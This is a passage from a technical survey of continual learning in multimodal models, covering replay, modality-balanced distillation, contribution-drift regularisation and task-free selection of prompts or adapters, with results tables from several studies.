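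When one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, replaying both equally did not protect the two-arm skills, because training on one arm suppressed the other arm's movements. Zhu and colleagues had to replay two-arm examples twice as often. The model also learned best when every task used the same scale for its action values. If the scale changes between tasks, the same number stands for different movements in old and new examples.

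### The same replay in changed scenes

In November 2026, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues repeated the March experiment with Pi0 and the same memory of 1,000 frames per task (*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*). They then tested the learned tasks in LIBERO-Plus, which changes one thing at a time: the background, lighting, camera position, object layout, robot's starting position, sensor noise or wording of the instruction. The changed-scene figures are averages over all seven kinds of change.

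| Sequence | Familiar scenes: success after learning (%) | Familiar scenes: forgetting | Changed scenes: success after learning (%) | Changed scenes: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79 | 2.6 | 52 | 40 |
| Object | 91 | −0.5 | 64 | 48 |
| Goal | 72 | −1.7 | 47 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56 | −3.6 | 18 | 16 |

Forgetting on LIBERO-10 averaged only 16 points because the model's success rate was low to begin with. The average also counts forgetting on the last task as zero, since no task follows it. Allowing for that, the model lost practically all its success in changed scenes on both Goal and LIBERO-10, often after just one or two more tasks.

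The two studies are consistent because Ruiz and colleagues reproduced the near-zero forgetting in familiar scenes, and the March study did not test changed ones. But their results narrow the claim that the model is "resistant to forgetting". The memory contains only frames from the training scenes, so replay does not directly train the model to keep succeeding under another camera angle or wording. Similarly, when CLIP was trained with iCaRL, it retained the tasks in the stream but lost much of its zero-shot ability.

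Both studies also found that useful information can remain in a model after it loses a skill. Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear models to read the positions of the gripper and the object from Pi0's internal features. Linear models trained on familiar scenes failed on changed scenes, but new ones trained on the changed scenes recovered much of the information. The features still contained the positions in a different form, which may be why the rest of the model could not use them. The vision encoder drifted only slightly more in changed scenes than in familiar ones. The difference was larger in the layers that combine images with text and largest in the layers that produce actions.

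The November study covers one model, one replay setting and one random seed. It also does not report how a jointly trained Pi0 would do in the changed scenes, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning on narrow data, whatever the order. A more varied memory is the obvious next thing to try. New camera angles would need more images, but rewording the stored instructions would take almost no space. The model is sensitive to wording, since success on Goal right after learning fell from 72% to 25% when only the instructions were reworded.

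## When modalities change at different rates

When distillation acts on the internal features of a fusion model, the usual penalty is the average change over all tokens, from text and image alike:

$$L_{\text{FD}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i^{\text{new}}-h_i^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i^{\text{new}}$ and $h_i^{\text{old}}$ are the feature vectors that the current and previous models produce for token $i$. The formula weights all tokens equally, so the modality with more tokens gets more of the total weight.

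In the visual question answering experiments of Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Continual Learning in Visual Question Answering with Modality-Aware Feature Distillation*, a question has about 9 tokens. An image has about 33 if an object detector describes its regions, and about 199 if the model takes in patches. The question's share of the weight is therefore

$$\frac{9}{9+33}\approx 21\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{9}{9+199}\approx 4\%$$

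Suppose the average squared change is 4 for the 9 question tokens and 1 for the 199 image patches. The penalty is $(9\times4+199\times1)/208\approx1.13$. Moving every question token back to its old position would lower it by only 15%, even though the question tokens have changed more. If each modality had half the weight, the same correction would lower the penalty by 80%.

The question's share also depends on choices unrelated to the task, such as image resolution. Doubling an image's height and width would produce about four times as many patches and cut the question's share to about 1%. EWC has a different limitation in shared layers. Because its penalty applies to weights that process both image and text tokens, it cannot protect one modality's features more than the other's.

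### Which modality changes more

Yu and colleagues report that models forget some modalities faster than others, and give vision degrading faster than language as an example. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues looked for this difference in three models, UNITER, ViLT and VL-Pythia. The team built VL-Pythia, a multimodal language model, from an image encoder and the language model Pythia because existing models of this kind had usually been trained on the questions used in the test. Each model learned three streams of five tasks. One stream was the sequence of question types from Nikandrou's 2022 study. In the other two, each task covered a group of objects, chosen at random ("diverse content") or by category, such as animals or food ("taxonomy content").

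The measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. It asks whether two models treat the same examples as similar. One computes the similarity of every pair of examples in the first model, does the same in the second, and compares the two tables. In the simplest version, $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' features, with one row per example and each column shifted to an average of zero:

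$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each example had a single number instead of a vector, this would be the squared correlation between the old numbers and the new ones. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same.

After each task, the team used CKA, a measure of similarity, to compare the model's current features for first-task data with its features right after it learned the first task. They did this separately for questions and images, then divided the CKA for questions by the CKA for images. The ratio was at least 1 in every layer, stream and model, so image features had changed at least as much as question features. In UNITER, the ratio stayed near 1 until the last three layers, while in ViLT and VL-Pythia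 it peaked in the middle layers. UNITER and VL-Pythia had frozen image encoders, so the changes in their image features must have come from later parts of the model.

CKA misses some changes. Kornblith and colleagues designed it to ignore rotation and uniform scaling, because two networks can learn the same thing in differently oriented spaces. If all the question features rotated together while the image features stayed fixed, the question features' CKA would still be 1. Such a relative rotation could matter in shared attention layers, as it can between CLIP's encoders. The ratio also doesn't show how large the changes are, since 0.9 divided by 0.6 and 0.3 divided by 0.2 both give 1.5.

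### Giving text more weight

The team's method, MAFED, averages the penalty within each modality and then combines the two:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{text}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{image}}$$

The balanced version sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. Compared with the plain average, this raises the weight of a question token relative to an image patch by a factor of about 22. The gradient-based version estimates how much the answer depends on each modality. At the start of each task, it runs stored examples through the model and measures how steeply the loss on the answer changes with the features of each modality. If $I_{\text{text}}$ and $I_{\text{image}}$ are the average squared sizes of these gradients, then

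$$\alpha=\frac{I_{\text{text}}}{I_{\text{text}}+I_{\text{image}}}$$

This gave text the larger weight in all three models. In VL-Pythia, text had more than 90% of the weight in every layer, so by this measure its gradients were over nine times as large as the vision gradients.

Both versions therefore protect images less and text more, even though images had changed more according to CKA. A method that protected the faster-changing modality would do the opposite. The gradients suggest a better reason to favour text, since a small change in the question's features can damage the answer more than a similar change in the image's features.

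VL-Pythia's forgetting fits this explanation. When the largest version, with one billion parameters, trained without protection against forgetting, its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 9.7 points on the stream of changing question types but did not fall on the two streams of changing objects.

### How much the weighting helps

The table gives final accuracy, averaged over five task orders for UNITER and ViLT and three for VL-Pythia. All the distillation methods also use replay, with 1,000 stored examples per task.

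| Final accuracy (%) | EWC | Replay | Plain distillation | Balanced | Gradient-based | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, diverse content | 66.26 | 66.47 | 66.67 | 66.77 | 66.52 | 69.76 |
| UNITER, taxonomy content | 67.70 | 66.76 | 66.94 | 67.05 | 66.84 | 70.08 |
| UNITER, question types | 66.77 | 69.01 | 69.53 | 69.58 | 69.34 | 72.54 |
| ViLT, diverse content | 61.80 | 64.22 | 64.57 | 64.78 | 65.00 | 67.51 |
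| ViLT, taxonomy content | 63.69 | 63.52 | 64.24 | 64.51 | 64.63 | 67.84 |
| ViLT, question types | 60.25 | 65.61 | 67.70 | 67.76 | 67.67 | 72.41 |
| VL-Pythia 160M, question types | 41.55 | 53.56 | 56.19 | 57.53 | 57.65 | 65.65 |
| VL-Pythia 410M, question types | 66.83 | 70.25 | 70.76 | 70.82 | 71.06 | 71.96 |
| VL-Pythia 1B, question types | 66.78 | 69.66 | 71.85 | 72.19 | 72.69 | 73.44 |

Plain distillation adds about 1.0 point to replay on average, and balancing the modalities adds another 0.3. The balanced version beats the plain one in all nine rows, which suggests a real effect, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between task orders. For UNITER on question types, for example, the gain is 0.05 points and the standard deviation of the balanced version is 0.55. The gradient-based version helps VL-Pythia more but does worse than plain distillation for UNITER on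 all three streams.

If the token count were the main problem, balancing should help ViLT much more than UNITER, because questions have 4% of the weight in ViLT and 21% in UNITER. It helps ViLT slightly more on the two object streams (by 0.21 and 0.27 points, against 0.10 and 0.11 for UNITER), but the gains on question types are nearly equal. EWC, which makes no distinction between modalities, beats every distillation method for UNITER on taxonomy content. Different rates of change may well be common, but in these experiments they explain little of the forgetting that remains after replay and ordinary distillation.

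The weighting matters more without replay. In one task order, the largest VL-Pythia reached 63.5% with plain distillation alone and 67.7% with the balanced version, compared with 62.8% for sequential fine-tuning. With replay added, the two distillation methods reached 72.1% and 72.9%, probably because replay already protects the text features that plain distillation underweights. The gradient-based version reached 64.1% without replay, so weighting the modalities evenly worked better than weighting them by estimated importance. Both results are weakly supported because they come from a single task order.

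### Unequal learning on new tasks

A model can also learn too little from one modality when a new task arrives. In *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a multimodal language model on nine tasks, including captioning, answering questions and locating objects. Fine-tuning changed the language model more on some tasks and the vision encoder more on others. A fixed division of new adapters between the two would therefore suit some tasks badly.

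Before each task, D-MoLE decides how to divide its adapters between the language model and the vision encoder. It computes the gradient of the loss on about 1% of the new data, without updating any weights, and measures the gradient's size in each module. Each module gets adapters in proportion to this size. If the size is 3 for the language model and 1 for the vision encoder, and there are 24 adapters to place, the language model gets 18 and the vision encoder 6. Within each module, the adapters go to the layers with the largest gradients. One weakness is that a gradient measured over all of a module's weights tends to be larger for a larger module, so the division may partly reflect module size.

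D-MoLE finished with an average score of 82.2, compared with 62.0 for the best competing method and 83.2 for joint training. The average mixes accuracies with captioning scores, which can exceed 100. But D-MoLE also keeps separate adapters for each task and selects among them at test time. Removing the balance between language and vision lowered performance, and placing adapters uniformly and without task-specific selection lowered it a great deal. The separate adapters probably provide most of the protection against forgetting.

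### When a model starts relying on another modality

Training on a new task can change how a model uses its features without changing the features themselves. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of one sound feature and one video feature, and recognises a violin when the total is positive. For a clip of a violin, both features equal 1, so with a weight of 1 on each, the total is 2. If training on a new task changes the video weight to −1.5, the total falls to −0.5 and the classifier no longer recognises the violin, even though both features still equal 1.

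Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Modality Contribution Drift in Multimodal Continual Learning*, call such a change in reliance modality contribution drift. Their "contribution" is the effect of a modality on a prediction, unlike that of Sekeh and Wisell, which is a cosine similarity between tasks. To measure it, they run the model on every combination of modalities, replacing the features of the missing ones with zeros. For each combination $S$, they compute the log-odds of the correct class,

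$$B(S)=\log\frac{p(S)}{1-p(S)}$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. With sound and video, the contributions are

$$C_{\text{sound}}=B(\text{sound})-B(\text{neither})$$
$$C_{\text{video}}=B(\text{video})-B(\text{neither})$$
$$C_{\text{both}}=B(\text{both})-B(\text{sound})-B(\text{video})+B(\text{neither})$$

The last one is the interaction, or what the combination adds beyond the two separate effects. The figures below are invented.

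| Input | Log-odds before the new task | Log-odds after it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1 |
| Sound | 1 | 0 |
| Video | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Before the new task, sound contributes 2, video 1 and the interaction 1. Afterwards sound contributes 1, video 2 and the interaction 1.

The drift score combines the change in the total size of the contributions with the change in their proportions. If $c$ is the list of contributions and $m$ the sum of their absolute values, the score for one example is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

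$$\left|m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}}\right|+\min(m_{\text{new}},m_{\text{old}})\left\lVert\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{new}}}-\frac{c_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{old}}}\right\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. In the example, the total stays at 4 and two proportions change by a quarter each, so the score is $0+4\times0.5=2$. Yet with both modalities present, the model is exactly as confident as before.

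Zhang and colleagues tested whether keeping features stable also keeps contributions stable. They took the losses that link sound and picture in AV-CIL and CrossSDC and added them to iCaRL. They tested on AVE and on UESTC-MMEA-CL, a dataset of 32 activities recorded in first person with video and two motion sensors. The added losses reduced feature drift by 59–70%, but contribution drift by only 7–20%. Part of this difference may come from measuring feature drift with CKA, which ignores rotations of the features, even though a rotation could greatly change the output of a classifier trained on the old directions.

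### Keeping the contributions steady

The team's regulariser, CMCDR, adds a term to the loss of an existing continual-learning method. With replay, it works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the model from before the current task.
2. Run stored examples through both models with every combination of modalities. Two modalities give four combinations, and three give eight.
3. Compute the contributions to the log-odds of each example's correct class.
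4. Penalise differences between the two models, both in the contributions themselves and in their proportions.

Without replay, the inputs come from the new task and belong to none of the old classes, so the method compares the contributions for every old class. A new recording of a helicopter can still show how strongly its sound counts for or against "violin". LwF uses new inputs in much the same way. To check whether new-task examples can stand in for old ones, Zhang and colleagues ranked the old classes by the drift measured on each kind of example. The rank correlation was 0.79 on AVE and 0.72 on the activity recordings.

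Adding CMCDR to six methods on each of six benchmarks reduced average forgetting in all 36 comparisons, by 0.85 to 11.55 points, and raised average accuracy by 0.88 to 7.66 points. Three of the benchmarks involve recognising classes, and three involve answering questions about images or videos with sound. The table shows forgetting for the three methods that appear on every benchmark.

| Forgetting | LwF | LwF with CMCDR | EWC | EWC with CMCDR | iCaRL | iCaRL with CMCDR |
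|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVE | 35.11 | 26.35 | 68.97 | 57.42 | 25.60 | 17.36 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 16.55 | 12.64 | 31.84 | 24.96 | 40.57 | 34.29 |
| UESTC-MMEA-CL | 49.37 | 38.65 | 29.84 | 22.06 | 22.86 | 17.15 |
| VQAv2 | 26.85 | 21.01 | 30.62 | 25.03 | 12.48 | 8.62 |
| Split-AVQA | 30.49 | 24.11 | 40.69 | 33.27 | 33.76 | 27.45 |
| Split-MUSIC-AVQA | 30.14 | 24.88 | 32.58 | 26.41 | 33.16 | 27.12 |

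Methods designed for several modalities generally forgot less before CMCDR was added. On AVE, CMCDR reduced AV-CIL's forgetting from 6.77 to 5.31 and raised its average accuracy from 71.4% to 75.9%, close to the 77.3% from joint training. On VQAv2, LwF with CMCDR averaged 22.4%, less than half of the 51.6% from joint training.

The extra runs through the model lengthened training by roughly a third to a half. Applying the penalty to only a quarter of the examples reduced the extra time to 17% for iCaRL on AVE and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A stronger penalty also made new tasks harder to learn. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered iCaRL's accuracy on new AVE tasks from 76.9% to 74.6%.

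Zhang and colleagues also tried OGM-GE and CMoB, two methods from ordinary multimodal training that strengthen whichever modality is learning too little. Both reduced forgetting and drift, though less than CMCDR did. Some tasks depend mostly on sound or mostly on vision, so a weak modality does not always need strengthening. CMCDR instead preserves whatever balance the model had for the old task.

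### Does contribution drift cause forgetting?

Part of the connection is true by definition. The contributions add up to the difference between the log-odds with all modalities and with none:

$$B(\text{both})=B(\text{neither})+C_{\text{sound}}+C_{\text{video}}+C_{\text{both}}$$

If the log-odds with no input stay the same, the correct class's lead over another class can shrink only if a contribution changes. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that a correct prediction among the old classes stays correct as long as the total change in the contributions is smaller than the remaining margin. A larger change can cause an error but doesn't always, because changes in different contributions can cancel out, as in the invented example.

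In their data, drift is associated with forgetting. Without CMCDR, the six methods tested on AVE rank in the same order on both measures, from EWC with the most to AV-CIL with the least. They also grouped old classes on AVE by how much each class's full-input log-odds had changed, then compared classes with high and low drift within each group. Average forgetting was 74.5% with high drift and 63.8% with low drift for iCaRL, and 65.1% and 53.1% for LwF. This control is rough because the size of the change still varied within each of the three groups, and the grouping did not separate rises in the log-odds from falls.

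Other results show that lower drift does not always mean less forgetting. Replay and distillation in iCaRL made the model more accurate than fine-tuning at later stages, but reduced drift on AVE only from 0.813 to 0.779. EWC with CMCDR had a drift of 0.375 but 57.4 points of forgetting, while AV-CIL without CMCDR had a drift of 0.649 and only 6.8 points of forgetting. A likely reason is that the drift score compares each class only with those the model could recognize when it first learned that class, so the model can misclassify an old class's examples as later classes without affecting the score.

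Intervening on the contributions provides stronger evidence. When CMCDR reduces drift, forgetting also falls. But CMCDR is also a form of distillation, and any additional distillation might have reduced forgetting. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested versions that use the same examples and modality combinations but match something other than the contributions.

| Forgetting on AVE | iCaRL | LwF |
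|---|---|---|
| No addition | 25.60 | 35.11 |
| Matching output probabilities | 23.63 | 33.78 |
| Matching log-odds, relative to no input | 18.89 | 28.41 |
| Matching separate contributions (CMCDR) | 17.36 | 26.35 |

Matching probabilities helped little, so extra distillation alone does not explain the gain. The method in the third row uses the same information as the contributions, without dividing it into sound, video and interaction, and achieves about four fifths of CMCDR's reduction for iCaRL and three quarters for LwF. Matching log-odds on complete inputs alone would show how much the benefit depends on removing modalities, but the reported comparisons do not include this test.

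CMCDR reduced drift in all 21 old classes on AVE, but forgetting still rose in two of them with iCaRL and in one with LwF. In one of the iCaRL cases, drift fell from 0.391 to 0.180 while forgetting rose from 17.0% to 22.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some drift is useful, because learning a new task can also improve predictions on an old one that relies on the modalities in a similar way, but they have not yet tested this.

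## Choosing the right prompt or adapter when image and text together define the task

Separate prompts or adapters protect earlier tasks only if the model uses the right ones. This is easy in CLiMB because the task is given for every test input. Without that information, a method must use the input to choose the prompts or adapter. The earliest prompt methods came from image classification and chose prompts using only the image.

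### How L2P and DualPrompt choose

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, introduced L2P, which keeps a pretrained image model frozen and stores a pool of learned prompts. Each prompt has a key, a learned vector that serves as its address. For each image $x$, L2P works as follows:

1. Run the frozen model on the image and take its summary feature as the query, $q(x)$.
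2. Compute the cosine similarity between the query and every key.
3. Take the $N$ prompts with the most similar keys and place them in front of the image's tokens.
4. Run the frozen model on this longer input to get the prediction.

Training adjusts the selected prompts and pulls their keys towards the query. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) compares this to clustering, since each key ends up near a group of similar images. The prompts add only about 0.1% to the model's parameters. DualPrompt selects task-specific prompts with the same kind of image query, and also has general prompts for what the tasks share.

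### One photograph, two questions

Suppose a model learns to answer questions about colour and then about number, using the same street photographs. At test time it receives one photograph twice, once with "What colour is the car?" and once with "How many cars are there?" The query $q(x)$ contains nothing about the question, so its similarity to every key is the same both times, and L2P inserts the same prompts.

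A multimodal model would still read the question, so identical prompts do not force identical answers. The greater harm comes during training. If the model selects prompts 3 and 7 for the photographs while learning colours, it selects them again for the same photographs while learning to count. The selection error then causes forgetting, because the new training overwrites what those prompts stored about colours. L2P can optionally steer new tasks away from prompts that earlier tasks used often, but only during training. At test time it selects the prompts with the nearest keys, whatever the question is.

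More precise matching does not solve this. *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* (2025) gives each task one key per class and computes a separate query for each task by running the image through the model with that task's prompt. The two questions about the car would still produce the same queries.

### One question, two kinds of image

Selecting a prompt or adapter by text alone fails when the same question requires different knowledge for different images. "Is anything unusual here?" could refer to a street photograph or a chest scan. The text vector is the same, so a text-only selector uses the same module for both, although the photograph requires knowledge of traffic and the scan requires knowledge of lungs.

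*MM-Prompt* (2025) describes two settings for continual visual question answering that correspond to these failures. In "question increment", each task adds new question types about the same object classes, so the image is little help in identifying the task. In "class increment", each task adds new object classes but keeps the same question types, so the question identifies the task only if it names the object.

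Adding the two similarities can resolve both cases. The invented figures below are for a street photograph paired with the question "How many cars are there?"

| Stored task | Image similarity | Text similarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Counting in photographs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Counting in scans | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The sum of the image and text signals identifies the right task, whereas the image alone cannot separate the two photograph tasks and the text alone cannot separate the two counting tasks.

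### Prompts for two modalities

TRIPLET, a 2023 method for continual visual question answering, has separate prompts for the image, the question and their fusion. Even with separate prompts, if the image selects the visual prompts and the question selects the text prompts, the two questions about the car get different text prompts but share their visual ones, which training can overwrite as before. *MM-Prompt* criticises existing prompt methods for relying on features from one modality in this way. It selects prompts with a query that mixes both modalities, and lets the visual and text prompts exchange information.

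Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ModalPrompt*, brought selection by both modalities to multimodal language models. Each task has ten prompt vectors, and a small network condenses them into one prototype $p_t$ for task $t$. Frozen CLIP encoders turn the input into an image vector $v$ and a text vector $u$, and the score for each task is

$$\cos(p_t,v)+\cos(p_t,u)$$

ModalPrompt inserts only the prompts of the three highest-scoring tasks, so the compute needed to run the model does not grow with the number of tasks. Small ranking errors also do less harm, because the right task's prompts are still used if it ranks second or third.

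If all the vectors have length one, the score equals $p_t\cdot(v+u)$. The method therefore compares each task with the sum of the image and text vectors, so it would select the same prompts for two different inputs with the same sum. Storing separate image and text prototypes for each task avoids this.

DRAPE, the method in Hu and Zhou's *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026), does store both, but it also generates a new set of prompts for every input. It condenses the instruction into ten vectors, uses cross-attention to gather the relevant image features for each, and turns the results into ten prompts. The two questions about the car therefore produce different prompts, as would the same question about a different photograph.

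DRAPE trains a separate generator for each task, so it must choose which one to use. It concatenates the CLIP vectors of the instruction and the image, then picks the task whose stored prototype is most similar to the combined vector. Training updates 32 million parameters per task, including a projector that all tasks share. Each stored generator takes up about 21 MB.

Hu and Zhou tested DRAPE with LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model with seven billion parameters, on CoIN, a sequence of eight tasks that includes science questions, image classification and locating objects. Final accuracy averaged 67.48%. It fell to 66.31% when they removed the image from the prompt generator's input, although the router that chooses the generator still used both image and text. About 70% of the loss came from one task, questions about the VizWiz photographs, where accuracy fell from 54.43% to 47.77%.

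### Grouping by text, then weighting by image

In *CRAM*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on one answer format, such as multiple choice, badly damaged its performance on other formats, even when the content of its answers was right. Visual skills carried over better. While the model trained on VizWiz captions, its score on Flickr30k captions stayed above the untrained model's, though below what direct training on Flickr30k achieved. CRAM therefore uses instructions to separate tasks and images to share modules between them.

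It first assigns each instruction to a group by its CLIP text vector. If the best group's similarity exceeds the second best's by more than 0.1, the instruction joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. Each group contains several experts, which here are LoRA modules, and each expert has a centroid, a learned point in the space of image features. For an image feature $\xi$ and centroids $w_k$, the weight of expert $k$ within the group is

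$$\omega_k=\frac{\rho_k}{\sum_j\rho_j},\qquad \rho_k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\xi-w_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ablation nearly removes one modality from the selector. It uses UCIT, a sequence of six tasks including captioning, questions about scientific figures, and visual arithmetic.

| Version of CRAM | Final average on UCIT |
|---|---|
| LoRA experts with an ordinary learned router | 53.31 |
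| With text groups | 66.38 |
| With text groups and adaptive expert sizes | 68.92 |
| With image centroids as well (full method) | 74.73 |

The text groups add 13.1 points and the last step adds 5.8. The last step also introduces a penalty that keeps new experts from duplicating old ones, so image-based selection may account for only part of the 5.8 points. All the versions have about the same number of parameters, with an average LoRA rank of about 8.

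Image information can also hurt performance if the method uses it badly. When cosine similarity replaced the Gaussian function, CRAM scored 55.29, well below the version without centroids. A likely reason is that cosine similarities differ too little between experts. Values of 0.9 and 0.7 give weights of 56% and 44%, so an unsuitable expert contributes nearly half. With the Gaussian function and CRAM's setting of $\sigma=2$, distances of 1 and 5 give weights of 95% and 5%.

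### Selecting by text alone, with shared experts

In *SEARS* (November 2026), Wang, Cheng and colleagues returned to selection by text. They found that most tasks in four benchmarks have distinctive instructions, but a few have instructions that overlap, such as the VizWiz and Flickr30k captioning tasks in UCIT and the general question-answering sets GQA and VQAv2 in CoIN. SEARS lets overlapping tasks share an expert. Before training on a new task, it compares the average text vector of the task's instructions with those of earlier tasks. If the highest similarity is at least 0.95, SEARS continues training the matching task's expert. Otherwise, it trains a new one.

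At test time, SEARS computes a probability for each task and adds up the probabilities of tasks that share an expert. For example, if VizWiz and Flickr30k share an expert, and an instruction has a probability of 0.5 for VizWiz, 0.4 for Flickr30k and 0.1 for another task, the shared expert gets a weight of 0.9. Confusing the two captioning tasks therefore does no harm.

Sharing an expert removes one kind of selection error, but later training can overwrite what the expert learned earlier. When SEARS simply continued training the shared expert, the final VizWiz score was 48.00, compared with 57.87 for a model trained on VizWiz separately. The full method combines the expert's old and new weights, favouring larger weights and larger changes, which raised the score to 54.40.

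### Selection errors and forgetting inside a module

A wrong answer after a long task sequence can come from the wrong module or from the right module working less well than before. Wang and colleagues separate the two cases with the law of total probability:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{right})\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{right})+P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{wrong})$$

where "right" and "wrong" refer to the choice of expert. The cost of a selection error depends on how badly the wrong module does. If the right module succeeds 70% of the time and the selector is correct for 90% of inputs, a wrong module that succeeds 58% of the time brings the total down to 68.8%. If the wrong module succeeds only 10% of the time, the total is 64%.

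Hu and Zhou measured selection errors directly by giving the final model the correct generator for every input.

| Choice of generator in DRAPE | Final accuracy on CoIN (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct generator supplied | 68.17 |
| DRAPE's own router | 67.48 |
| Always the last task's generator | 57.65 |

Selection errors therefore lower the score by only 0.7 points, even though the router often confused GQA with VQAv2. The two tasks are so similar that either generator can handle both. Always using the last generator means using the wrong one for seven of the eight tasks, yet this lowers their scores by only about 12 points on average.

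Forgetting can also occur outside the selected module. DRAPE keeps training a shared projector, so it restricts the projector's updates to directions that earlier tasks hardly used. Without this restriction, average accuracy fell from 69.01% right after learning each task to 64.86% at the end. With it, accuracy fell from 68.05% to 67.48%. The extra drop without the restriction must come from changes in the projector, because the router compares frozen CLIP vectors and the restriction does not affect its choices.

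A fall and later recovery in accuracy is not enough to identify which kind of error occurred. In Hu and Zhou's test of L2P, accuracy on ImageNet was 39.4% right after training, 1.7% two tasks later and 33.9% after one more. L2P may have selected the wrong prompts for a while, but sequential fine-tuning, which has no prompts to select, showed the same pattern on ImageNet, falling to 0.0% and later recovering to 28.5%. Only a test with the correct module supplied can distinguish selection errors from other causes.

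### The November 2026 results

Two other papers from the same month also select experts without task labels. *CoPre-MoE* (Hu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) merges experts that do similar work into a shared pool and compresses the rest. It selects experts using an internal feature of the language model, taken just before the model begins its answer. To help choose among the compressed experts, it also measures how similar the image and instruction are to each task's averages, giving the two modalities equal weight.

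Merged experts keep all their original keys. Replacing these with one average key lowered the UCIT score from 73.93 to 72.95, so a single key seems too crude for an expert that serves several tasks. The paper does not test the selector with one modality removed.

*On Demand, Not Uniformity* (Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CIRA-MoE, which selects experts separately for each token. An expert contributes only if its similarity to the token exceeds a threshold learned for that expert.

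The table gives final averages for methods built on LLaVA-1.5. The parameter counts measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to size.

| Method | Basis for selection | UCIT | CoIN | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModalPrompt | Sum of image and text similarity | 52.53 or 67.93 | 55.06 | 20M trained per task |
| DRAPE | Joined image and text vectors | 69.41 | 67.48 | 32M trained per task |
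| CRAM | Text, then image | 74.73 | – | – |
| SEARS | Text | 74.32 | 70.27 | 305M stored for UCIT |
| CoPre-MoE | Image, text and an internal feature | 73.93 | 70.00 | 78M in adapters |
| CIRA-MoE | Each token's features | 69.56 | – | – |

Hu and Zhou measured ModalPrompt's UCIT score at 52.53, while Tang and colleagues measured it at 67.93. SAME, another expert-based method, scored 73.07 in the CRAM paper but 67.12 in the SEARS and CoPre-MoE papers. CRAM has a higher raw score than SEARS or CoPre-MoE but the smallest lead over SAME, at 1.7 points, compared with 6.8 for CoPre-MoE and 7.2 for SEARS. CoPre-MoE's score also varied with task order, from 71.83 to 73.93 over four orders, a wider spread than the gap between the top three methods.

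The strong results of SEARS are evidence that a selector does not always need the image. On these benchmarks it rarely does, because most datasets have their own style of instruction. CoPre-MoE scored much higher than SEARS on VizWiz (62.83 against 54.40), where instructions are ambiguous. Selection can explain only part of that difference, since even a separately trained expert in the SEARS paper reached just 57.87.

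### When the task is unknown at test time

All the methods in the table infer the module from the input, but they differ in whether they use one module or combine several. DRAPE uses a single generator, while SEARS mixes all its experts in proportion to their probabilities. In a test on ten specialised tasks, SEARS lost less of its earlier performance when it mixed experts than when it used only the most probable one.

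An input may also belong to none of the learned tasks. Most of these selectors cannot represent this case, because their weights always add up to one. In CRAM, an image at distances of 10 and 11 from two centroids is far from both, but the nearer expert still gets 93% of the weight. CIRA-MoE is an exception. If a token meets no expert's threshold, the frozen model processes it unchanged.

Forced selection did little harm in the one test of this kind. Tang and colleagues trained CRAM on UCIT and then tested it on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images from many subjects. CRAM averaged 35.28%, 1.5 points above the untrained model, although its humanities score fell by 1.1 points.

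Tang and colleagues also reworded the UCIT instructions in four ways. CRAM put 99.98% of the new versions in the same group as the original, and average accuracy fell by only 0.23 points. However, the rewording kept each task's required answer format, which is a strong clue to the task. A person who asks "How many cars are there?" would usually not specify an answer format.

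## Language models that read images: interference in the projector and the shared model

Answer format helps a method choose the right adapter, but it is also one of the first things a multimodal language model loses when the same weights are trained on successive tasks. Those weights may be in the language model or in the projector that supplies it with visual tokens, and the damage depends on which weights are trained.

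### One training step on a counting task

Suppose a model that already answers general questions about images is now learning to count. The training example is a street photograph, the question "How many cars are there?" and the answer "3". One step works as follows:

1. The vision encoder and the projector turn the photograph into several hundred visual tokens.
2. The language model receives these tokens and the words of the question, and gives a probability to every possible next token.
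3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "3". For longer answers, the losses of the individual tokens add up.
4. Training works backwards from the loss and adjusts every weight that is not frozen.

Nothing in this loss measures whether the model can still write a caption, follow an older instruction or solve a text problem.

| Part that changes | What passes through it | What can get worse |
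|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Every image | Visual detail in all tasks |
| Projector | Every image, but no text | Reading and locating things in images, and sometimes answer format |
| Language model | Images and text | Older instructions, answer format and text-only skill |

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured how much each choice reduces general performance. They trained LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in sequence (recognising birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text and telling the time) and tracked its scores on eight general benchmarks.

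| Weights trained | Gain on new skills (points) | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
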